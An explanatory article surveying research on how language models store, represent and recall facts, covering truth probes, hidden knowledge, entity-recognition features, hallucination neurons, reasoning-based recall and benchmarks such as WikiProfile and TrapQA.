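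Neither explanation shows that next-token prediction must cause the damage, but a different objective can help a model learn rare facts. Liu and colleagues tested this on PopQA, a set of questions, many about obscure subjects. The base model Qwen3-8B answered 16.3% of the questions correctly, although the right answer was among its most probable candidates for 37.1% of them. Further next-token training on facts raised accuracy to 38.5%. Adding a preference loss, which lowered the probability of the wrong answers the model rated most probable, raised it to 48.6%.

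The difference was greater with Llama3-8B. Next-token training alone lowered accuracy from 23.7% to 13.4%, while the combined method raised it to 50.2%. Used alone, the preference loss reduced accuracy for both models. The gain came from teaching the model which of its likely answers were false while it continued to learn the true ones.

### From small models to large ones

Because researchers control the training data in these experiments, they can change one factor and see its effect. They have found that sentence order affects recall and that written steps help with comparisons, which nobody could establish by questioning a released model. But a percentage from one of these experiments is a poor estimate of how often a large model fails.

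One reason is that the results depend heavily on the material. Masked fine-tuning reversed 99.5% of facts about symbols but only 16.7% of facts about nonsense words, and Ma's method fell from nearly perfect to 10% as names grew from one token to three. Success with symbols may therefore be weak evidence of success with ordinary names. Invented people are also unrealistic in how their attributes relate: Allen-Zhu and Li chose nearly all of them independently at random, whereas a real person's university and subject make some employers much more likely than others.

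Some of the failures persist in larger experiments, which weakens the objection that they are due to small scale. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results with 20 million people and models of a billion parameters, and Berglund's experiment used a model with 175 billion. However, many of the experiments added facts by fine-tuning, while real models learn most facts in pretraining. This difference can matter a lot. When Balesni and colleagues replaced one invented fact with a real one, the accuracy of direct answers rose from chance to 20%. The reversal curse, though, has appeared in both kinds of training.

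The composition experiments also did not include reasoning models. Some models wrote out a step or two, which helped greatly, but none of the experiments tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do this unprompted for an unfamiliar question.

In tests on real facts, a large model may answer a two-step question about a famous singer's spouse because it has combined two facts, or because a web page in its training data stated the answer. Balesni and colleagues warn that researchers who overlook the second possibility may credit a model with reasoning when it has only recalled the answer.

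## What model internals show about stored facts

Researchers who have a model's parameters can look inside it to see whether it combined two facts or only recalled an answer. Each layer of a model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 numbers per token. Researchers can read these numbers or change them, depending on what they want to find out.

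### Reading activations and changing them

To read activations, researchers run a model on statements that they know to be true or false and record the numbers at one layer. They then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart, and test it on new statements. Most probes are linear. They multiply each activation $h_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and add up the results:

$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d$$

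A high score $s$ means "probably true". The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far a statement's activations lie along it.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes. They may copy activations from one run of the model into another (patching) or add a chosen vector to the activations (steering).

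In an invented example with two activations, true statements average (3, 1) and false ones average (−1, 1). The difference is (4, 0). Adding it to the activations of a false statement at (−1.2, 0.7) gives (2.8, 0.7), which the probe would classify as true. If the model's answer also changes to "true", this direction affects how the model judges the statement. If the answer stays the same, the probe has found something the model doesn't use to judge it. Steering can also mislead, because adding a large enough vector produces activations that never occur in normal use.

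### Directions for true and false statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) applied both methods to LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used simple statements about where cities are, what Spanish words mean and which of two numbers is larger. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly.

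These probes show that the models represented something about truth beyond the probability of the text. Marks and Tegmark tested this with negated sentences. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, so the likely sentence is false. Truth and text probability had a correlation of −0.63 across the negated statements about cities and −0.89 across those about Spanish. The researchers also trained probes on text that made no factual claims and ended in either the most probable token or the hundredth most probable. These plausibility probes worked where the true statements were also the probable ones, but did worse than chance on some datasets where they were not.

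For the causal test, the model had to label Spanish statements TRUE or FALSE. Let $D$ be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over statements. The effect of steering false statements towards truth is

$$\frac{D_{\text{false, steered}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

This is 0 if steering changes nothing, and 1 if steering makes the model label false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. A matching formula measures the opposite change. The table gives the results for directions calculated from the difference between two averages, as in the invented case.

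| Direction learned from | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Number comparisons | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about cities thus changed the models' output about Spanish vocabulary. The last row is harder to interpret because a direction that detects truth poorly still had a considerable effect. Marks and Tegmark suspect this is because true Spanish statements were nearly always probable too (a correlation of 0.95), but they could not fully explain it.

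Later work found that truth directions generalize less widely than these results suggest. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated sentences it scored about 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means it rated nearly all the false sentences above the true ones. This would happen if the early layers represented only the association between Paris and France. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

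Researchers have disagreed about whether truth probes can handle negation, perhaps partly because they probed different layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed another reason, that a probe's success depends more on the model than on the probe itself. According to Poulis and colleagues' summary of its results, truth directions carried over well to simple logical variants of a statement but less well to question-answering benchmarks.

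Probes did worse on counting than on negation. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on these, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The model evidently represented some of the information, but along a different direction. Sums with several operations gave similar results. Even adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one. Longer statements were also harder, so length may explain part of the decline. Still, these models do not seem to represent the truth of every claim along a single direction.

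### Right answers that models do not write

Probes can also help predict whether a model's own answers are correct. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that information about correctness is concentrated in the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. On trivia questions, a probe at that position had an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral 7B, compared with 0.75 for the best method based on output probabilities. For Llama 3 8B the advantage was smaller, 0.83 to 0.79. Probes rarely did better than the output probabilities on a different kind of task from the one they were trained on.

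Orgad and colleagues then had the models answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. This raised accuracy, by 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions. The largest gains were on questions where the model had shown no preference for the right answer.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this observation into a measurement. For each question they collect right and wrong answers, form every pair of one right and one wrong, and calculate

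$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer ranks higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A model has hidden knowledge if a ranking based on its activations gives a higher average $K$ than any ranking based on its output probabilities. One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. With two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, there are eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B gave these results:

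| Ranking method | Top answer | $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | BMW | 3/8 |
| Probability of "True" when asked to check it | BMW Group and Volvo Buses (tied) | 5/8 |
| Probe on activations | Volvo Buses | 8/8 |

The full test had about 1,700 closed-book questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, $K$ was on average 40% higher for the probe than for the best ranking from output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, largely because Llama did well when prompted to check an answer. Some hidden knowledge can therefore be accessed by changing the prompt.

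Other facts were much harder to get the model to state. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers that the researchers sampled were wrong. When they added the right answer by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong one for 9% of all questions.

Despite the 40% gap in ranking, accuracy rose only from 21.2% when the models always chose the most probable token to 23.7% when the probe picked from 1,000 samples. It reached 32.0% when the researchers added right answers that were missing from the samples, which requires already knowing those answers.

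Researchers train the probe on labelled answers, so it might supply knowledge that the model lacks. Gekhman and colleagues kept the tested facts out of the probe's training data. The right answers in those data were also ones that the model had written as its first choice, so training did not reward the probe for favouring improbable answers. A more serious limitation is that ranking requires only recognising a right answer among candidates, which is easier than recalling it.

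### Recognising a name

Models also have internal signals for whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found these signals using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Many of these directions respond to one recognisable kind of content. The researchers called a player, film, city or song "known" if Google's Gemma 2 got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it got them all wrong. Across all four types, one direction was active almost only for known entities and another almost only for unknown ones. The "unknown" direction responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men".

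Steering changed whether the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model answered questions. When the researchers added the "unknown" direction, the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also declined to answer about a famous basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction made the model invent facts about a player who does not exist. The steering was strong, at about twice the size of the activations, and its effects were weaker in two larger models.

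The "unknown" direction works partly by reducing attention to the name in later layers, where the model would normally extract facts about it. Ferrando and colleagues found both directions in the base model. So next-token prediction had already produced an internal signal that later training could connect to the words "I don't know", even though it does little to train a model to write them.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features, which are units that are easier to interpret than the model's own, and mapped how these features affect one another. They then tested the result by changing the corresponding activations in the original model.

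In a conversation, features that lead Claude to say it can't answer are active by default, and features for a familiar subject switch them off. Claude therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it does not recognise. When the researchers activated the familiarity features for Batkin, Claude named a sport, apparently at random. Claude also guessed when they gave it the start of a sentence about Batkin outside the conversation format, continuing with "Pickleball".

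This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact requested. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which other people wrote. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the familiarity features, which inhibited the refusal even though the model could not supply a correct title. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. This failure may partly explain why models invent references to books and articles. The share of facts seen only once in training explains those errors poorly.

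The traced mechanism is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues had to change features by large amounts to get these effects, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to stop Claude from answering the question about Michael Jordan.

### From Dallas to Austin

The same method can show whether a model takes an intermediate step without writing it down. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced that change.

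"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It reports one route from Dallas to Austin through Texas, and another that goes there directly. Recall and reasoning can therefore contribute to the same answer, and a behavioural test that tries to decide between them may wrongly assume that only one was involved.

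Claude succeeded, while the models that Balesni and colleagues trained on pairs of invented facts failed. The facts about Texas are far more familiar, and Claude is a different model, so this comparison doesn't show what caused the different results. One example also doesn't show how often such a step occurs. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that their published cases are successes. On the remaining prompts, the model may use shortcuts or mechanisms that the method cannot detect.

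### Neurons that predict hallucination

Some researchers have looked for neurons, the single units inside a layer, that signal a false answer. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked six models each trivia question ten times and kept the questions that a model got always right or always wrong. A probe that used fewer than one neuron in a thousand then classified new trivia answers as right or wrong with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons. The probe mostly worked on questions about invented things too, but in Llama 3.1 8B it was right only 43% of the time.

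When Gao and colleagues amplified these neurons, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, drop a correct answer when challenged and follow harmful instructions. They therefore associate the neurons with excessive compliance. The same neurons predicted errors in the base models, and instruction tuning changed them less than most other neurons, which is good evidence that they arise in pretraining. Gao and colleagues also attribute them to the next-token objective, but their experiments cannot establish this because they did not include models trained on another objective.

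*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on two 4-billion-parameter models. Prediction succeeded again for Gemma 3, with an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia and 0.97 on biomedical questions, though only 0.63 on a set of web questions. Switching the neurons off lowered Gemma's trivia accuracy slightly, from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Accuracy should have risen if the neurons simply caused false answers. The scoring rules count refusals as wrong, so part of the drop may have come from the model declining to answer more often.

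The selected neurons were also not unique. Of the 22 that Cavus and colleagues examined in Gemma, 19 were closely correlated with neurons the probe had not selected, and resampling the training data changed the selection considerably. The name "hallucination neurons" is therefore misleading if it suggests a small part of the model that developers could remove.

### Inside reasoning models

The activations of reasoning models contain information that their written reasoning leaves out. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined a model that reasons in text before forecasting an event, and tested how it responded when articles were removed from its input or distracting material was added. Changes in the score of a probe on the model's activations had a correlation of 0.57 with changes in the forecast, compared with 0.22 for changes in the written reasoning. In 107 cases, removing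 an article changed the forecast but not the reasoning, and the probe still got the direction of the change right 78.5% of the time. The study tested forecasts rather than stored facts, but it suggests that a reasoning trace may not be a full record of how a model reached its answer.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which probes on certain layers could detect whether a reasoning model's answer was correct. This signal was closely related to whether the model went back over its work. Other studies it covers found directions for backtracking in base models, which suggests that later training partly teaches models when to use abilities they already have.

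### Plausibility, common belief and truth

Training on next-token prediction alone can lead a model to distinguish true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) shows how this happens in a one-layer transformer. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model predicts the rest of a text better if it can identify which kind the text contains.

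A model can predict text better by tracking whether the text is accurate, as an invented corpus shows. Suppose that each text answers two questions, both correctly in 80% of texts and both incorrectly in the rest, and that each question has only one wrong answer. A model that ignores the first answer can do no better than give the correct second answer a probability of 0.8, for an average loss of 0.50. A model that checks the first answer against a stored fact can predict the second with certainty, for a loss of zero, but it must have stored the facts first. The networks that Ravfogel and colleagues trained likewise memorised individual facts before they learned to separate true from false.

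A text predictor therefore represents more than plausibility, at least for simple facts that its training texts mostly get right. But the evidence does not separate truth from common belief, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their uncontroversial statements cannot. If nearly every text named Sydney as Australia's capital, the same mechanism would probably mark the Canberra texts as unreliable, unless they were right about everything else.

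A model may represent the truth internally and still give a wrong answer. Gemma's activations ranked Volvo Buses first, but the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Orgad and colleagues suggest that mechanisms favouring likely text may override those favouring true text. If so, the next-token objective causes errors mainly when the model selects its output, and training that rewards correct answers could in principle fix them without adding any facts.

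## Tests of whether released models use facts they have stored

Outsiders can ask a model for the same knowledge in several ways and compare its answers, even though they cannot read the activations of most commercial models. If the model answers correctly when asked one way but not another, missing knowledge cannot fully explain the failure. Researchers first used these comparisons to look for lasting effects of training on next-token prediction, and later to measure how often models fail to recall or use facts they have stored.

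### Probable answers are easier to produce

The early tests concerned procedures rather than facts. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted from the training objective that models would do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should not matter. A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues published results supporting this prediction, from tests of five models on 11 tasks, in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*.

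One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of one, "cat" becomes "dbu". The same method decodes every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the hidden sentence was probable and 13% when it was improbable. When it had to reverse the order of a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if not. GPT-4 also did better when the task was more familiar. It translated 42% of sentences into the most common version of Pig Latin, a children's word game, but only 23% into a rare version that is no more complex.

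McCoy and colleagues claim only that improbable answers are harder for models, not that models cannot produce them. Their tests mostly used plain requests, and they note that asking a model to write out its steps can raise accuracy substantially.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a reasoning model, an early version of OpenAI's o1, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Its accuracy on the cipher still depended heavily on probability, ranging from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It did nearly as well on the least probable sentences as GPT-4 had done on the most probable.

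The effect of unfamiliar tasks mostly disappeared, though partly because the tasks were too easy for o1. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was still better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It could form acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, but it used far more tokens than for first letters. These results are two years old, and the effect may well be smaller in current models, but they show that reinforcement learning can greatly reduce an error associated with prediction without removing its cause.

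### Stored facts that models fail to recall

For factual questions, the corresponding failure would be a fact that a model has stored but does not produce when asked. Calderon and colleagues measured how common this is in 13 models, using the definitions of encoding and knowledge introduced earlier. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. These are the questions for one fact, that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who helped form the Scottish band Love and Money:

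| What the questions test | Number | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2 | The Wikipedia passage up to the bassist's name, to complete or to answer a question about |
| Recall in the original direction | 2 | Which bassist formed the band with three former members of Friends Again? |
| Recall in reverse | 2 | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with those three musicians? |
| Recognition | 4 | The four recall questions again, each with four answers to choose from |

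The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the facts from the openings of 10,000 Wikipedia pages and to write the questions. They discarded a fact if a web search suggested that any of its questions was ambiguous. They also manually checked 237 facts on which the strongest models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43.

A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either encoding task, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four recall questions. The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 25% to 33% when they answered without reasoning, and still failed to recall 11% to 12% with reasoning.

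Missing facts are still a serious problem for small models. The one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts tested, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. Making the model larger mainly increased how many facts it stored, but it also left more stored facts that the model could not recall without reasoning, up to 40% of the total.

The failures were most common for obscure facts and reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues ranked the Wikipedia pages they used by page views and compared the top and bottom fifths. The recall figures in the table are percentages of the facts that the model had encoded.

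| Model and facts | Encoded | Recalled without reasoning | Recalled with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, popular pages | 99.5% | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, obscure pages | 94.5% | 63.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5, original direction | – | 82.9% | about 95% |
| GPT-5, reversed | – | 74% | 93% |

Of every 100 facts from obscure pages, Gemini 3 Pro could recall about 60, had stored about 35 that it could not recall directly, and had not stored about 5. The statistical proofs about facts missing from the training data cannot explain the 35 facts that were stored but not directly recalled. The results resemble the experiments with invented biographies, in which models had memorised texts but could not answer questions about them.

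The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret. For every model, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the right answer was among the options. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one. But a model that sees the band "Love and Money" among the options can answer the direct question, who its bassist was, and check whether the name matches the one in the reversed question. The results are therefore also consistent with the explanation suggested by the original reversal-curse experiment, that training on one direction does not teach the other.

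The figure of 25% to 33% also depends on a strict definition of knowing a fact. A model that answers three of the four questions every time still counts as not knowing it. GPT-5 fails less often when asked only in the original direction, on about 17% of the facts it had encoded. The encoding test is more lenient, since a model needs to pass only one of two tasks and the passage may contain hints that the short question lacks. But the test seems to miss few stored facts. Fewer than 0.5% of facts failed it but passed all the recall questions without reasoning.

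When models failed, their responses rarely indicated it. Fewer than 5% of all responses were partial answers, refusals or answers that could not be checked. However, the prompts asked for only the answer, which may have made expressions of doubt less likely.

By reasoning before they answered, models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The difference would probably be smaller if reasoning mainly helped models work out answers from other facts. The models also answered more consistently when they reasoned, so they were not just producing more varied guesses. It is not obvious why writing before answering should help, since each question asks for a single fact and has no steps to work through.

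### Why reasoning helps with a simple question

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use facts they have stored. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Comparing the same model in both modes holds its stored knowledge constant. The test set had 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions with corrected answers, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which asks about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels.

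Their main measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. Researchers usually estimate it from a larger number of samples. If a model gives $n$ answers and $c$ of them are right, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. If 5 of 100 answers to a question are right, pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, is 5%, but pass@10 is 42% and pass@50 is 97%.

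If reasoning only made fairly likely answers more likely, a model without reasoning would catch up as the number of samples, $k$, increased, because it would eventually produce the same answers. But the advantage of reasoning lasted up to 100 samples for every model and both sets of questions, and it often grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of $k$. Reasoning therefore produced right answers that the same model practically never gave without it. These may include some of the "hidden" facts that earlier probes had found in models' activations but the models did not state in 1,000 attempts.

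A high pass@100 does not make a model reliable, because a user who does not know the answer cannot tell which of the 100 responses is right. A model could also score well by guessing many different years when asked for a date. But reasoning raised ordinary accuracy too, and the questions in EntityQuestions have so many possible answers that varied guessing would rarely succeed.

Reasoning also did not help more with questions labelled complex than with simple ones. Fewer than 100 questions in SimpleQA-Verified needed several steps, so the comparison is imprecise, but it does not support the idea that the gains came from breaking questions into parts.

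Gekhman and colleagues then tested whether the content of the reasoning trace matters. They replaced each trace from Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer from there. On SimpleQA-Verified, the model got 26.2% of the questions right this way, compared with 20.6% when it did not reason at all. On EntityQuestions, it got 55.4% right, compared with 45.7%. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain did not come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode. Each extra token gives a transformer another pass through its layers before it answers, and the model seems to use this computation even when the words carry no useful information. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

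With its real traces, the model's accuracy was 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. These figures exclude a few questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that meaningless text provided most of the gain when the model answered only once. The content of the traces mattered more when the model could answer many times.

Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts stated in each reasoning trace. They removed any that repeated the question or linked it to the correct answer or the model's own answer. They then switched reasoning off and gave the model the question with the remaining facts. This short list recovered most of the gain in pass@k from reasoning, and did much better than meaningless text of the same length.

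One question asked for the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, the model named Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached the right answer, Birendra. It also answered Birendra when given only the facts about the earlier kings, but when given filler text instead, it named the seventh king. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming, in which a model recalls related facts that make the right answer easier to recall.

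The lists might have given the answer away, since a listed fact could still include it in another context. In a stricter version of the test, the researchers removed every fact that contained the answer. The gain was smaller but still well above the gain from filler.

Priming can also mislead a model, because the facts it recalls along the way may be false. Gekhman and colleagues used the same model, this time with web search, to check every fact in the traces. On SimpleQA-Verified, traces whose facts were all true led to a correct answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

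Hard questions could explain part of this difference, since a model that knows little about a subject is likely to get both the related facts and the answer wrong. To account for this, the researchers compared traces for the same question, plotting the success rate of traces with false facts against that of traces without them. The fitted line had a slope of 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions, where 1 would mean no systematic difference. False facts were still associated with wrong answers, but much less strongly than the raw percentages suggest. The researchers did not test the effect of inserting false facts, so a false fact may sometimes have been only a sign that the model was already making errors.

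Choosing traces that contained only true facts would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This is more useful for guiding training than for answering questions, because anyone who can check each fact by web search could usually look up the answer directly.

### Two facts known separately but not together

A model that can recall a fact may still not use it when a question requires it. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* with a benchmark called TrapQA. Its larger part, Scientist QA, has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then adds one fact that rules out one of them.

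For example, one question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture, was a Foreign Member of the Royal Society and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten because Einstein received the prize. In separate conversations, the researchers also asked whether each man had received it. If a model answers both of those questions correctly but chooses Einstein in the main question, it has apparently failed to use facts it has stored.

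The models answered without search, using either little or much reasoning. The last column of the table shows the results when the prompt included profiles of both scientists.

| Model and amount of reasoning | Errors | Errors when both separate answers were right | Errors with profiles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.50% | 2.01% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.15% | 2.59% | 0% |
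| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.22% | 2.62% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.26% | 6.25% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56% | 6.04% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.76% | 7.91% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.90% | 18.99% | 0.17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.23% | 34.46% | 3.38% |

Models could make the comparison almost perfectly when given the facts, so the difficulty was recalling the right fact while answering another question. In most settings, more than half of the errors were on questions for which the model had answered both separate questions correctly. The share was 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot, GPT-5.2 slightly and Gemini not at all. Gemini's low error rates warrant some caution because Gemini helped write the questions.

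These shares probably overstate what the models knew, since a model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. A rough correction assumes that whenever a model got exactly one of the two separate questions right, it knew one fact and guessed the other at random. About as many of the cases in which it got both right would then be lucky guesses, with the same error rate on the main question as the cases in which it got only one right.

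With little reasoning, Claude answered exactly one of the two separate questions correctly in 667 cases and made 266 errors on the corresponding main questions. It answered both correctly in 2,233 cases and made 424 errors. If 667 of those 2,233 cases were lucky guesses and included 266 of the errors, removing them leaves 158 errors in 1,566 cases, or about 10%, which is still a considerable rate. With more reasoning, Claude made 66 errors after answering both separate questions correctly. The same correction would remove them all, so guessing could account for them. The correction barely affects Gemini, which seldom got only one right. The evidence that models fail to use known facts is therefore strongest when they reason little, and the failure rate after longer reasoning may be very low.

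The study also tested whether models simply pick the more famous name, with fame measured by the length, page views and external links of a scientist's Wikipedia page. In every setting, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. For example, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning was wrong 8.20% of the time in those cases and 13.52% in the rest. Models have probably stored more facts about famous people, which makes those people easier to rule out.

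Hu and colleagues conclude that the misleading association must be narrower, such as a link between a person and a particular award or university. That could be right, but a simple theory of frequency would not have predicted it, and they did not measure how often such links occur in training data.

### The car wash

The other part of TrapQA concerns practical choices like one that became popular on social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They have to drive, because the car must be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, and that only five of 53 models consistently gave the right answer in a later test.

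TrapQA has 500 questions of this kind. In one, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the user asks whether to bring the tractor or walk over without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose wrongly on 3.6% of the questions, GPT-5.2 on 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16.2% and DeepSeek's non-reasoning model on 36.4%.

Models almost certainly know that a car wash needs a car, but they don't always use that fact. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a question that depends on it 20 times, and the model never answered correctly. When the model had to set out the situation and the task first, it answered correctly 85% of the time. Giving it details about the car and where it was parked instead raised accuracy only to 30%. The instruction to state the task supplied no facts about cars, though the experiment was small and used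 only one question.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models on 1,145 requests, each with an impossible premise hidden among numbers that invite calculation. A typical premise was carrying water with a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases. When the researchers asked only about the underlying point, without the task, models that had gone along with an impossible request could often state what was wrong with it. Some had even noted the problem in their original answers before going ahead. These figures are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers kept questions that had already made a strong reasoning model fail.

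Hu and colleagues explain such errors as a competition between associations. In their model, a prompt activates several "keys", each a feature that points to a kind of task. "50 metres" points to choosing how to travel, and "car wash" points to what washing a car requires. Many texts connect short distances with walking, so the first association starts with more weight. In the scientists example, the link between Einstein and a famous achievement can similarly outweigh the words "did not".

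Let $\pi_s$ and $\pi_*$ be the weights that training gives to the shortcut and to the correct association. Let $P_s$ be the probability that the shortcut leads to the wrong answer, and $P_*$ the probability that the correct association leads to the right one. Their main theorem is then approximately

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong answer})}{P(\text{right answer})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_*} \times \frac{P_s}{P_*} \gtrsim 1$$

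The result depends almost entirely on its assumptions. The shortcut is by definition the more frequent association, so the first ratio is at least 1, and the researchers assume that the second is too. They also assume that once the prompt has activated the two associations, nothing else in it changes their relative weight. Under that assumption, the wording of a question cannot favour the right association, so the more common one must prevail.

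Hu and colleagues relax this last assumption in an extension of the theorem, which lets the prompt multiply or divide the weight of each association by up to a factor $B$. The shortcut is then sure to keep more weight than the correct association only if it starts with more than $B^2$ times as much. Suppose the link between short distances and walking starts with 100 times the weight of the link between car washes and cars. If $B$ is 5, the shortcut still has at least 100/25, or four, times the weight of the correct association. If $B$ is 20, the prompt could reduce the ratio to 100/400, and the correct association could win. The theory therefore gives a definite prediction only if one knows how much a prompt can change the weights.

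Li and colleagues measured such a shift in seven models with public parameters. They compared the car-wash question with one about walking or driving to a coffee shop, at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For each distance $d$ they calculated

$$s(d) = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

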